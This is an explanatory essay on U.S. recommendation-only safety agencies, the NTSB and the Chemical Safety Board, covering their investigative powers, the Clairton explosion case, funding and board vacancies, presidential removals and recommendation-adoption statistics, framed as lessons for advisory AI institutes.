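# Safety agencies that can only recommend: the NTSB, the Chemical Safety Board and what they imply for advisory AI institutes

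## What a recommendation-only safety agency is

A recommendation-only safety agency is a public body that investigates accidents and issues safety recommendations but cannot make rules, fine anyone or order anything to stop. The United States has two well-known ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation, rail, road, shipping and pipeline accidents. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Their recommendations take effect only if someone else, such as an airline, a refinery, a standards committee, a regulator or Congress, decides to act on them.

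Governments have since set up similar bodies for artificial intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models and publish findings or guidance, but neither can bind the companies whose models it examines. The NTSB opened in 1967, so there is more than half a century of experience with non-binding safety advice. How much of that experience applies to AI depends partly on the kind of body that produced it.

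### Four powers

Public bodies that deal with accidents may have up to four powers. The first is to investigate, which means getting onto the site, collecting the wreckage, interviewing witnesses and obtaining documents, by subpoena if necessary. The second is to recommend, which means addressing a specific request to a named recipient. The third is to make rules that bind a whole industry. The fourth is to punish, by fining a company, withdrawing a licence or shutting a plant.

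The NTSB and the CSB investigate accidents and make safety recommendations. The CSB "does not issue citations or fines" (CSB 2025). Senator Ted Cruz said in an opening statement at a hearing that the NTSB has no regulatory authority over transport safety, and that whether its advice is followed depends on its credibility as an investigator (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*).

| Body | Investigates | Recommends | Makes rules | Punishes |
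|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-only agency (NTSB, CSB) | Accidents, as a standing job | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator (FAA, OSHA, EPA) | Mainly possible breaches of its rules | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspector general | Waste, fraud and mismanagement in government | Yes | No | No |
| Commission of inquiry | One event | Yes, then disbands | No | No |
| Confidential reporting scheme | No; it collects reports | Mostly alerts | No | No |

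Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also send investigators to accidents, but for a different purpose than recommendation-only agencies do. OSHA mainly checks whether the employer broke a rule. Jordan Barab, who has worked at both OSHA and the CSB, told WTOP that the CSB can also pursue causes that no regulation covers. Typical examples are worker fatigue, neglected maintenance and a poor safety culture.

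An inspector general's formal powers most resemble those of a recommendation-only agency, since the office can investigate and recommend but cannot compel. However, it examines how a government body runs itself and would not investigate why a valve burst. The EPA's inspector general also serves as the CSB's, as the law firm King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* explains, and its reports on the board concern management. EPA OIG (2026) listed the board's empty seats among the CSB's greatest vulnerabilities to waste and mismanagement.

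A commission of inquiry does ask that kind of question. One example is the British Court of Inquiry into the Flixborough chemical plant disaster, which reported in 1975. But such a commission dissolves after investigating one event, so no staff remain to ask the recipients five years later what they did about the advice. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a confidential reporting scheme. It collects voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, many of them about near misses (events that could have caused an accident but did not), and removes the names. It can identify a pattern and send out an alert, but it does not establish the cause of a crash.

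### Why Congress split investigation from regulation

The NTSB began with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA and other regulators whose work the board had to examine. Congress cut those ties with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, stating that the board's job includes judging the regulators' rules and practices and may lead to conclusions unfavourable to them. An accident can trace back to a design that the FAA certified or a maintenance schedule that it accepted, so the FAA would be judging its own decisions if it ran the inquiry alone.

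Congress applied the same idea to chemicals in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which created the CSB on the NTSB's model. According to WTOP, frustration had grown over how poorly existing agencies investigated major chemical disasters. The statute, quoted in Mondaq's *Presidents FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB Reorganize CPSC*, bars the EPA, the Department of Labor (OSHA's parent) and any other agency from supervising or directing the CSB's members and staff. The board received its first funding and began work only in 1998, according to the opening pages of the CSB's *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026).

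An agency that cannot punish may also hear more candid accounts, because a mechanic who expects to lose his licence over what he says has good reason to say little. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the aviation standard that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains, accordingly makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. American law provides a related protection by barring the use of the CSB's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident.

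That protection covers only the board's conclusions, and only in damages suits. It does not stop OSHA from investigating the same explosion, interviewing the same people and proposing a fine, so a witness who speaks to the CSB may still have reason to fear OSHA.

In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed closing the CSB, arguing that the board duplicates substantial capabilities at the EPA and OSHA, as Mondaq reported. Whether it is wasteful for two federal agencies to send investigators to the same ruined plant depends on whether they find the same things.

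### Two boards of very different size

The NTSB has a five-seat board, several hundred staff and roughly ten times the CSB's budget. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, including 131 in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. It sends each one to the organisation that can best act on it, which may be a federal or state agency, a manufacturer, an operator, a union or a trade association. Some of these organisations also supply staff and expertise to its investigations under what the NTSB calls the party system.

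The CSB has fewer than 50 employees and about $14 million a year, according to WTOP. Only two of its five board seats were filled in November 2025. Its remit covers any accidental chemical release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage, which is far more than its staff can investigate. Companies reported nearly 500 incidents to it between the start of 2020 and August 2025, according to TribLive's *Tiny chemical safety board, battling to keep funding, launches probe of Clairton*, and only the most severe get a full investigation. Over three years the board published 22 final reports containing 161 recommendations. The CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) describes this as the fastest pace in its history.

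### One investigation, start to finish

On the morning of 11 August 2025, workers at U.S. Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, were trying to clean a cast-iron valve made in 1953. The plant bakes coal into coke for blast furnaces and uses the toxic, flammable gas this produces as fuel. The valve sat on a pipe carrying that gas. Residue sometimes kept such valves from closing, so a contractor, MPW Industrial Services, pumped in pressurised water to wash it out while U.S. Steel employees worked the valve up and down. When they shut or nearly shut its two gates, the water could not escape. Pressure built until the valve body split, releasing about 19 pounds of gas. The gas exploded 24 seconds after the radio order to evacuate, killing two people, injuring 11 and doing an estimated $52.5 million of damage.

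The CSB announced an investigation the next day (Northey and Reilly, 2025, *Feds launch investigation into deadly Pa. explosion*). On Wednesday, a team of seven met the company and the United Steelworkers union to plan the work. On Friday, debris still blocked parts of the site. "We're not here to find fault or liability," the lead investigator, Bill Steiner, told TribLive. OSHA and the county fire marshal were also investigating.

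The CSB began publishing well before its investigators had answers. Its September factual update, *Fatal Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2025), described the split valve. Four of the nine valves that U.S. Steel had recovered were damaged, and investigators could not yet tell whether they had broken before the explosion or because of it. By then employees had described flushing valves with steam or water, though the company's written procedure mentioned steam but not water. The candour argument predicts this sort of admission. But OSHA also learned of the washing and based several of its citations on it, so we can't tell from this case whether workers told the CSB anything they would have kept from a regulator.

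In December the CSB issued two interim recommendations. U.S. Steel had already rebuilt the gas piping in almost the same place and was moving control-room staff to a building about 100 feet away. The company said it chose that building because the explosion had not physically affected it. People who had been inside told investigators that the windows blew out and glass flew everywhere, and one man said the blast threw him from his chair. The CSB asked the company to evaluate the location of every occupied building at the plant and then address the hazards it found.

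OSHA separately cited both companies in February 2026 and proposed penalties of $118,214 for U.S. Steel and $61,473 for MPW. U.S. Steel has contested its citations, and the dispute was still open when the CSB reported in August.

The CSB's and OSHA's findings overlap on the washing of the valve but differ on the buildings. The control rooms and break room stood less than 20 feet directly above the gas piping and were not designed to withstand an explosion. The CSB concluded that their location and construction led to both deaths and two of the five serious injuries, but none of the OSHA citations listed in its report concerns where the buildings stood. In this accident, at least, the CSB did not duplicate OSHA's work on the location of the buildings, which it had linked to both deaths.

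The reason the buildings were there also shows how a regulator can contribute to an accident. OSHA's process safety standard requires companies to consider the siting of buildings near hazardous processes, but in 1992 the agency said in a letter of interpretation that an exemption covered coke oven gas burned as fuel. In 2003 a hazard review team at Clairton recommended a siting study of the coke batteries. Management refused, saying that OSHA's standard did not explicitly cover the gas system, and did not change its position after a gas explosion at the plant injured 20 people in 2010. OSHA withdrew its 1992 interpretation in 2013, but the manager responsible for process safety at Clairton never heard about it.

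In its dealings with the CSB a month after the 2025 explosion, U.S. Steel was still citing OSHA's 1992 letter. It later argued that the plant held less gas than the standard's threshold of 10,000 pounds, and sent calculations from 2010 that came to roughly 7,000 but left out the entire unit that processes the gas. The CSB concluded that, on the information it had, the standard "appears to apply". It held the company responsible and did not name OSHA's letter as a cause. Still, for 21 years OSHA's reading of the standard gave the plant a reason not to look at its buildings. Investigators concerned only with breaches would have had little to say about the 2003 refusal, because there may have been no breach under OSHA's reading at the time.

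The board's two sitting members approved the final report on 3 August 2026 (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*). Both had to vote yes, because a tie means no action. The report came out a week later with seven recommendations, including the two from December, and none were addressed to OSHA or the EPA. Five went to U.S. Steel, covering the buildings, a written and tested procedure for washing valves, and a full safety management system for the gas. In the other two, the board asked the new parent company, Nippon Steel North America, to audit its plants and correct what the audits find, and asked MPW for written cleaning procedures and training.

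From then on, CSB staff assess each recipient's reply and the board votes on a status. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists the five new Clairton recommendations as open, awaiting either a response or a decision on one. Closing a recommendation means the board stops tracking it, which can happen whether the recipient complies or refuses. NTSB recommendations usually take several years to close.

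U.S. Steel meanwhile replaced some of the damaged valves, including the one that split, with new cast iron ones. The CSB regards cast iron as a brittle material that many published warnings say not to use for flammable gas. The agency had no power to prevent the replacement, which its report records in an appendix.

### A binding power at the NTSB

The definition fits the CSB closely but the NTSB less well, because the NTSB also has a job that is not advisory. It decides appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. An administrative law judge hears the case first, either side can appeal the judge's decision to the board's members, and the board's order binds the FAA unless a federal court overturns it.

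The NTSB's power to hear these appeals is a court's rather than a regulator's, because it cannot open a case against a pilot and only reviews penalties the FAA has already imposed. But the FAA must obey its orders, so the NTSB is not purely advisory, and "recommendation-only" is accurate only for its work on accidents. The appeals probably do little to explain why anyone follows its safety advice, because each concerns one person's licence. The board cannot use a ruling on one pilot to make the FAA redesign a runway or an airline change its training. On those matters it can only recommend, like the CSB at Clairton.

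## Independence: evidence, members and money

Congress gave the CSB and the NTSB broad powers during an investigation but very little power after it. A company may reject their recommendations without penalty, but it can be taken to federal court for ignoring a subpoena. The CSB, for example, could demand U.S. Steel's records about its old cast iron valves, though it could not stop the company from installing new ones.

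Those powers are of little use to a board that has no money to send investigators or too few members to approve a report. Both the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board have recently come close to that position.

### What investigators can demand

The U.S. Code's *National Transportation Safety Board* chapter lets an NTSB investigator who shows credentials and a written notice enter an accident site and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". Investigators may also inspect any related record, process or facility during reasonable hours. The board can order an autopsy and demand flight recorders. It can also require design data from a manufacturer, its suppliers or its parent company, so that it can run its own simulations instead of relying on the manufacturer's account of how the product behaves.

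The board cannot punish anyone who defies a subpoena. It has to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can then treat further refusal as contempt.

The NTSB's investigation generally takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except in shipping accidents. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds signs of a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead, though the board may continue its own work. Other agencies take part in NTSB investigations but do not help determine probable cause. For example, the FAA can explain how it certified an aircraft but has no say in whether the certification contributed to a crash.

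The label "recommendation-only" does not fully fit the NTSB, which can write binding regulations on how operators report accidents and preserve wreckage. Anyone who breaks them owes the government up to $1,000 for each day of the violation, and a person who knowingly hides part of a crashed civil aircraft faces up to 10 years in prison. But these rules only protect the investigation, so the board cannot use them to tell an airline how to train its pilots or maintain its aircraft.

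The CSB also has a reporting rule, under which a plant's owner or operator must notify the board within eight hours of any accidental release serious enough to fall within its remit. Congress told the board to write such a rule in 1990, but the board did so only after environmental groups sued and a federal court ordered it to in 2019. The rule took effect on 23 March 2020. According to Safety+Health's *Safety can't depend on a badge color*, owners and operators had filed 609 reports under the rule by the end of February 2026, including 334 that involved serious injuries and 92 that involved deaths.

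That is between eight and nine reports a month. Besides full investigations, the board publishes short summaries of reported incidents, which can reveal patterns that no single investigation would. The fourth volume included accidents in Martinez, California, and Freeport, Texas, in which contract workers took apart the wrong piece of equipment. CSB member Sylvia Johnson used these cases in March 2026 to call for better contractor management.

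However, the rule relies on companies to report themselves, and the CSB cannot penalise a company that does not. It has to refer the suspected violation to the EPA, a regulator whose work the CSB may have to criticise.

### Keeping findings out of damages suits

A company that hands over evidence after a fatal accident often soon faces lawsuits over it. The U.S. Code therefore bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages over the accident, and it gives the CSB's conclusions similar protection. The board can then say that a maintenance error caused a crash without deciding who owes damages.

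Under the NTSB's regulations, the protection covers the board's own report, which contains its conclusions, but litigants may use the factual reports that its investigators write. The underlying documents also remain open to ordinary legal discovery, so a company cannot shield a damaging memo by giving it to the NTSB.

Congress also limits what evidence the NTSB can release, giving up some openness to keep people willing to talk to the board. The NTSB cannot release cockpit voice recordings, although it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. It must also withhold safety information volunteered outside an accident investigation if it finds that disclosure would discourage others from coming forward.

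### The party system

The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in March 2024 that the agency works on about 2,200 domestic and 450 foreign cases in a typical year (hearing record, Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *National Transportation Safety Board Investigations Report*, 2025). With several hundred staff, the NTSB cannot keep a specialist in every engine, signalling system and ship's control, so it borrows them through the party system.

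The NTSB official in charge of an investigation chooses the parties to it from organisations that have qualified technical staff to offer and whose employees, products or activities were involved. After an airliner crash these might be the airline, the aircraft and engine makers and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right. Party representatives join groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, that examine subjects such as the engines or the maintenance records. The board's rules exclude lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants. Parties may propose findings at the end but do not take part in the board's analysis or its vote.

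This gives investigators access to people who know the equipment, and it lets the manufacturer learn early of a fault that it may be able to fix before the report comes out. But the company best able to explain a failed part may also have to pay for the failure.

The NTSB asked RAND, a research organisation, to examine the party system. In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), RAND concluded that parties had an inherent conflict of interest, which could damage the integrity of an investigation or public confidence in it. The danger was greatest after major crashes, when the parties expected costly litigation. RAND did not recommend abolishing the system, but advised the NTSB to draw more on outside expertise, for example from universities and government laboratories, so that the parties would not be its only source of specialist knowledge.

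RAND's concern is about incentives, which can matter even when a party doesn't lie. An engineer can answer every question truthfully and still not mention a test that nobody asked about. The NTSB can demand design data, but this helps only if the board has someone who can interpret the data without the manufacturer's help.

The system can also obstruct other inquiries, because parties accept limits on what they disclose during an investigation. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz complained that some companies had cited these terms to restrict what they gave Congress. He said they were wrong, because a non-disclosure agreement does not override Congress's constitutional power to inquire.

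### Boeing and the record nobody could find

The same hearing showed how these powers worked against a very large company. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB's preliminary report in February indicated that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory months earlier so that others could repair damaged rivets. Investigators wanted the paperwork for that job and the names of the people who might have done it.

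Senator Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said in her opening statement that she would ask "whether the documents even exist". Homendy then testified that, two months after the accident, Boeing had supplied neither the paperwork nor a list of the door crew. Boeing provided the names later that day. A week later, Homendy wrote to the committee that the company could not find any record of the work and had recorded over the factory's security video.

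Boeing supplied the names within hours of a public complaint in the Senate, without a court order. It never supplied a record of the work, and a subpoena would not have helped, because it can only produce a document that someone made and kept. Investigators learned something about how the factory ran from Boeing's failure to keep a record, but they still lacked direct evidence of who had opened the plug and who had closed it.

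Homendy also wrote in her letter that she feared the attention to names would discourage front-line workers from talking to investigators, and she told her staff to protect the identities of those who came forward. The NTSB had to press the company for names and then reassure the people named.

In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters unreleased details of the NTSB's investigation. The NTSB said this violated the party agreement and cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information. Boeing remained a party, but the board said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August and would not let it question other participants. Manufacturers value being a party, so the threat of losing those privileges gives the NTSB some leverage that does not depend on a court.

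### Transocean and the cost of delay

The CSB had a harder time with Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. Transocean refused to comply fully with the CSB's subpoenas and challenged the board's authority to investigate at all.

The company argued, plausibly, that Congress had given the CSB authority over releases from stationary sources, whereas the rig was a vessel that could move from well to well. It also pointed out that the law barred the CSB from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB could investigate. The government, which had gone to court to enforce the subpoenas, replied that the rig had been holding its position over the well and that the board was investigating the escape of gas that led to the explosion. A district court agreed with the government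 in 2013, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the decision in September 2014.

By then more than four years had passed since the explosion. The CSB published the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the accident. The subpoena dispute was not the only reason the report took so long, but a company that loses such a case may still gain by delaying the findings until public attention has moved on. Losing that attention is a serious problem for an agency that can only make recommendations.

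The NTSB clearly had the authority to investigate the Boeing airliner accident, but it was uncertain whether the evidence existed. Transocean could contest the CSB's investigation itself, because the statute was unclear about the limits of the agency's authority. A new investigative body would be more exposed to a challenge like Transocean's, because courts would not yet have settled where its authority ends.

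### Who pays for the Chemical Safety Board

The White House has repeatedly asked Congress to give the CSB no money, beginning in President Trump's first term. Its latest request, released on 3 April 2026, proposes zero dollars for fiscal year 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026). Its reason has barely changed. In the budget document, the White House argues that "CSB duplicates more than adequate capabilities in the Environmental Protection Agency," as KIRO 7 (2026), a Seattle television station, reported. The previous year's request also named OSHA as an agency whose work the CSB duplicates.

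On 26 May 2026 a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid failed at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The EPA, OSHA, the state's labour department and the CSB all investigated. Marty Cohen, who directs environmental and occupational health at the University of Washington, drew the same distinction between the agencies as Jordan Barab had. He told KIRO 7 that preventing the next accident may require knowing more than which regulations the company broke.

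This reply does not fully answer the argument, because several agencies do interview the same workers and collect some of the same documents, and a government could in principle save money by sharing that work. But the White House claims that the other agencies' capabilities are adequate without the CSB. Clairton is evidence against that claim, since OSHA's listed citations did not cover the buildings' location.

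The possible savings are also small. The CSB's budget is about $14.4 million a year, and it published 22 final reports over three years, so each report cost a little under $2 million even if the whole budget is charged to them. The Clairton explosion alone caused more damage than the board costs to run for three years. Whether the reports prevent enough accidents to pay for themselves depends on how often companies act on them, which this comparison doesn't measure.

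Congress has so far refused to close the board. In January 2026 it gave the CSB $14 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027, a House subcommittee first proposed about $8.2 million, a cut of more than 40 per cent. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reported the proposal while investigators were arriving in Longview. Catherine Sandoval, a former CSB member, said a cut of that size would probably force the board to shed staff. The full House Appropriations Committee then approved $14 million, and the deaths in Longview may have influenced the change. The full House, the Senate and the President still had to approve the money.

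The NTSB is in a stronger position. The U.S. Code requires it to send its budget request to Congress and the President at the same time, and forbids other agencies from demanding to approve the request first. Congress can therefore see what the board asked for before any White House cuts. The law authorises up to $151 million for the NTSB in fiscal 2027, although Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Even so, Homendy warned senators in 2024 that flat funding in later years would "devastate" the agency.

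### Empty seats at the Chemical Safety Board

The CSB has not had all five members since 2011, according to *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) by AIHA, a professional association for occupational health specialists. Steve Owens, who chairs the board, and Sylvia Johnson have been its only members since Sandoval left in July 2025. The quorum is normally three, but it falls when fewer than three members are in office, which allowed the two of them to approve the Clairton report.

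In May 2026 the EPA's inspector general warned that vacancies at the Chemical Safety Board may keep it from achieving its mission. So far, the board does not seem to be publishing reports much more slowly.

The inspector general found that a board with only one member could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. Staff could keep collecting evidence and drafting reports, but nobody would have the authority to issue them.

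The terms of both remaining members end in February 2027. The President must nominate replacements and the Senate must confirm them. If they don't do so in time, the board could have money and investigators but no members. Leaving the seats empty would then have much the same effect as the zero budget that Congress has rejected, but it wouldn't require a vote.

### Removals at the NTSB

Congress tried to protect the NTSB's members from political pressure. They serve five-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have relevant technical or professional expertise. A member whose term has ended may keep serving until a successor takes office, which reduces the risk of an empty board. Under the U.S. Code, the President may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

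In May 2025 the White House removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair. Experts could not recall an earlier firing of this kind at the board, according to the Associated Press's *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). Brown sued, alleging racial discrimination. The White House said it had removed him because of his performance, not because of bias, and that the President had acted within his rights.

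The White House dismissed NTSB member Todd Inman in March 2026. He had been the public face of the investigation into the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. The White House later said it had received reports that he drank on the job, harassed staff, misused government resources and missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of it and called his removal "a political hit job", according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. Some of those allegations, if true, might count as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Neither news organisation linked either removal to a particular board finding.

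Three months later, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The President had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business practices, without claiming any of the causes the law permitted. The Court held, six to three, that Congress could not limit the President to those causes, because FTC commissioners exercise executive power and must answer to the President. It left a possible exception for an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power", but declined to define where that power ends.

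An investigation board has a better claim to that exception than the FTC, because its main work is to find facts and give advice. The Supreme Court cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) as a reminder that not every federal office carries executive power. In the cited passage, the 1976 Court compared a commission's investigative and informative work to what Congress might assign to its own committees.

But the NTSB also decides pilots' appeals, writes regulations on accident reporting and goes to court to enforce its subpoenas. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists adjudication, rules for private parties and lawsuits in the name of the United States among the activities the Court treats as executive. The NTSB's power to compel evidence may therefore weaken its members' claim to protection from removal by the President.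 A board that could only request documents would have a stronger constitutional argument for independence but much less evidence for its investigations.

The Congressional Research Service described similar protections at other agencies as legally precarious. In early November, a federal judge in Washington cited the Supreme Court's June decision in ending a former NTSB member's suit, which alleged that the President had removed him because he is Black (Hoff, 2026, *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*). NTSB members should probably now assume that a president can dismiss them at will, at least until a higher court rules otherwise.

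The board has meanwhile shrunk to its minimum of three members. Michael Graham, its vice chair, announced in August that he would retire on 2 October (NTSB, 2026). The Senate had confirmed him for a new term only in May, and Ryan (2026) noted in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the announcement gave no reason for the timing. His departure left Homendy, Tom Chapman and John DeLeeuw, and no replacement had been reported by early November.

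With three members, the NTSB has just enough for a quorum, and its statute, unlike the CSB's, does not allow a smaller quorum when seats are empty. The requirement prevents a president from running the board through one or two loyal members. But one more resignation or dismissal could leave the board unable to exercise its formal powers until the Senate confirmed someone new.

### Two weaker designs

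The NTSB and the CSB were established by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to examine major computer security failures, was based only on an executive order. Its members were government officials and security specialists from private companies, most of whom had other full-time jobs. The board had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate.

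Cooperation was sometimes enough. Microsoft cooperated when the board investigated how hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts the company hosted, including those of senior American officials. The board's 2024 report still called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. However, refusing to help an inquiry into stolen government email would have damaged the reputation of a company as prominent as Microsoft. A less visible company might have refused, and the board could have done nothing about it.

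In January 2025, days into the new administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The dismissals halted the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The CSB has proved much harder to end by executive action, because Congress created it and has kept funding it.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients and became a statutory body in October 2023, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions, and the law generally prohibits it from disclosing what they tell it. Its powers to gather evidence are comparable to the NTSB's, and it protects witnesses more strongly.

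HSSIB's weakness is its place in government. In a July 2025 review, Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, recommended moving its functions into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. She argued that too many organisations were overseeing patient safety and sending hospitals recommendations. The government accepted the proposal, which would keep the investigators as a distinct branch.

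Such a merger might well reduce overlapping demands on hospitals. But it would put investigators inside an organisation whose own inspections may have missed the danger they are investigating. Congress ended that arrangement for the NTSB in 1974. A nurse might also hesitate to describe a mistake to an employee of the body that can prosecute her hospital, even if the law still kept her words confidential.

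## What counts as an adopted recommendation, and how many are adopted

The NTSB reports that it has closed 82 per cent of its recommendations in an "acceptable" status. The CSB reports that it has closed 88 per cent, but that figure includes recommendations that recipients refused or that events made pointless. The CSB's breakdowns imply that at most about 75 per cent of its recommendations have ended in action the agency judged acceptable.

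Totals that go back decades are also a poor guide to recent years. Of the aviation recommendations the NTSB issued between 2015 and 2019, recipients had carried out fewer than half to the board's satisfaction by January 2025.

### How a recommendation gets its status

A new NTSB recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". The recipient writes back to explain what it has done or plans to do, staff evaluate the letter, and board members decide the status. The CSB works in much the same way. The definitions in the table come from the NTSB's *Status Explanation* and the CSB's equivalent list.

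| What happened | NTSB status | CSB status | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient did more than the board asked | Closed: exceeds recommended action | Same | Yes |
| The recipient did what the board asked | Closed: acceptable action | Same | Yes |
| The recipient met the aim in another way | Closed: acceptable alternate action | Closed: acceptable alternative action | Yes |
| The recipient refused or never replied, and the board gave up | Closed: unacceptable action (a separate code covers silence) | Closed: unacceptable action/no response received | No |
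| The recipient persuaded the board to drop the request, or had already complied | Closed: reconsidered | Closed: reconsidered/superseded | No |
| Events removed the need, for example because the plant shut | Closed: no longer applicable | Same | No |
| The board issued a better recommendation instead | Closed: superseded, sometimes with a grade for what the recipient had done | Closed: reconsidered/superseded | Sometimes at the NTSB |

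The NTSB can close a recommendation as acceptable after a modest change. In 2022 part of a seaplane's tail control system came apart in flight, and the plane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing. De Havilland Canada then changed the maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part, and the NTSB closed its recommendation on the issue in April 2026.

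The CSB says on its website that it considers recommendations closed "when evidence of appropriate action has been provided". But its own list of codes includes closures for recommendations that the recipient refused or did not answer.

Both boards also grade open recommendations. They mark a reply acceptable if the recipient plans something that would satisfy the recommendation, and unacceptable if the recipient disagrees but might still change its mind. The CSB also gives the unacceptable grade when no reply arrives within 270 days. Chemical Facility Security News (2025) reported that the CSB gave this grade to five recommendations addressed to the Yenkin-Majestic Paint Corporation after staff had tried repeatedly to get an answer. Those five remained open because the CSB still hoped to persuade the company, so they did not yet count among its unacceptable closures.

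A board has some choice over when a refusal enters its statistics. Sneider, in *NTSB's mission is to make transportation safer, but recommendations sometimes go unheeded*, reported that NTSB policy gives recipients three to five years to act. After that, the board should close the recommendation as unacceptable unless it sees progress or thinks the issue is important enough to keep open. The statistics can also miss recommendations that have been adopted. Keith Holloway, an NTSB spokesman, told Sneider that railways and other organisations frequently carry out a recommendation without informing the board, so it stays listed as open.

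### The two rates

The closure rate measures how much of its advice an agency has stopped tracking:

closure rate = closed recommendations ÷ all recommendations issued

The acceptance rate measures how often the agency was satisfied when it stopped:

acceptance rate = recommendations closed as acceptable ÷ all closed recommendations

The CSB's breakdowns for January 2017 and April 2022 show how differently these can change. The first is in an archived copy of the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, and the second is in its *Office of Recommendations Stats* (2022), a set of slides for a public meeting. The heading on the slides gives a total of 841, but the rows add up to 861, which matches the percentages beside them.

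| | January 2017 | April 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 788 | 861 | +73 |
| Closed | 599 | 774 | +175 |
| of which acceptable or better | 523 | 641 | +118 |
| of which unacceptable or no response | 23 | 46 | +23 |
| of which no longer applicable | 44 | 63 | +19 |
| of which reconsidered or superseded | 9 | 24 | +15 |
| Closure rate | 76% | 90% | |
| Acceptance rate | 87% | 83% | |

The closure rate rose by 14 percentage points while the acceptance rate fell by four. The CSB was working through old recommendations and closed many of them without getting what it had asked for. Unless it also regraded some earlier closures, only 118 of the 175 additional closures, or 67 per cent, were acceptable. In fiscal year 2021, it closed 41 recommendations, ten of them as unacceptable.

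The CSB wrote in its report for fiscal year 2025 that it had "successfully closed" 902 of 1,025 recommendations. At least 46 of those 902 were not successes, because the CSB had recorded by 2022 that the recipient had refused or had not responded.

The running count on the CSB's website gives only open and closed totals. In July 2026 the CSB's *News Release Sign Up* page showed 927 of 1,047 recommendations closed, or 88.5 per cent. In August the CSB showed seven more recommendations in total but the same number closed, which lowered the share to 88.0 per cent.

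The closure rate therefore falls in a month when investigators issue many new recommendations. If Congress stopped funding new investigations but kept the staff who follow up old ones, the rate would climb towards 100 per cent. By late October, the CSB's *Records Details* page listed 932 of 1,061 recommendations as closed, or 87.8 per cent.

These totals set an upper limit on adoption. The CSB closed 158 more recommendations between April 2022 and late October 2026. If all of those closures were acceptable, there would be 799 acceptable closures in total, or 86 per cent of closed recommendations and 75 per cent of all those issued. If recipients did no better than they had between 2017 and 2022, the acceptable share of closed recommendations would now be about 80 per cent.

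### Why the NTSB's rate hardly moves

The NTSB's cumulative acceptance rate was 80.5 per cent in 1988 and 82.2 per cent in 2008, according to its *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information*. The rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent throughout those 21 years. The latest official figure, in the NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, is 82 per cent of more than 15,682 recommendations.

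It isn't clear what that percentage is a share of. Read literally, it is 82 per cent of all recommendations issued. The board had 1,143 recommendations open at the end of September 2025, so about 1,700 would have closed in some other way. If the board meant 82 per cent of closed recommendations, which is how acceptance rates are usually calculated, about 2,600 would have closed in some other way, a difference of more than 900.

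Either way, a cumulative rate is very slow to register bad news. Suppose the NTSB has closed 12,000 recommendations and judged 9,840 of the outcomes acceptable, a rate of 82.0 per cent. The next year it closes 100 more, and recipients have acted acceptably on only 50:

(9,840 + 50) ÷ (12,000 + 100) = 9,890 ÷ 12,100 = 81.7 per cent

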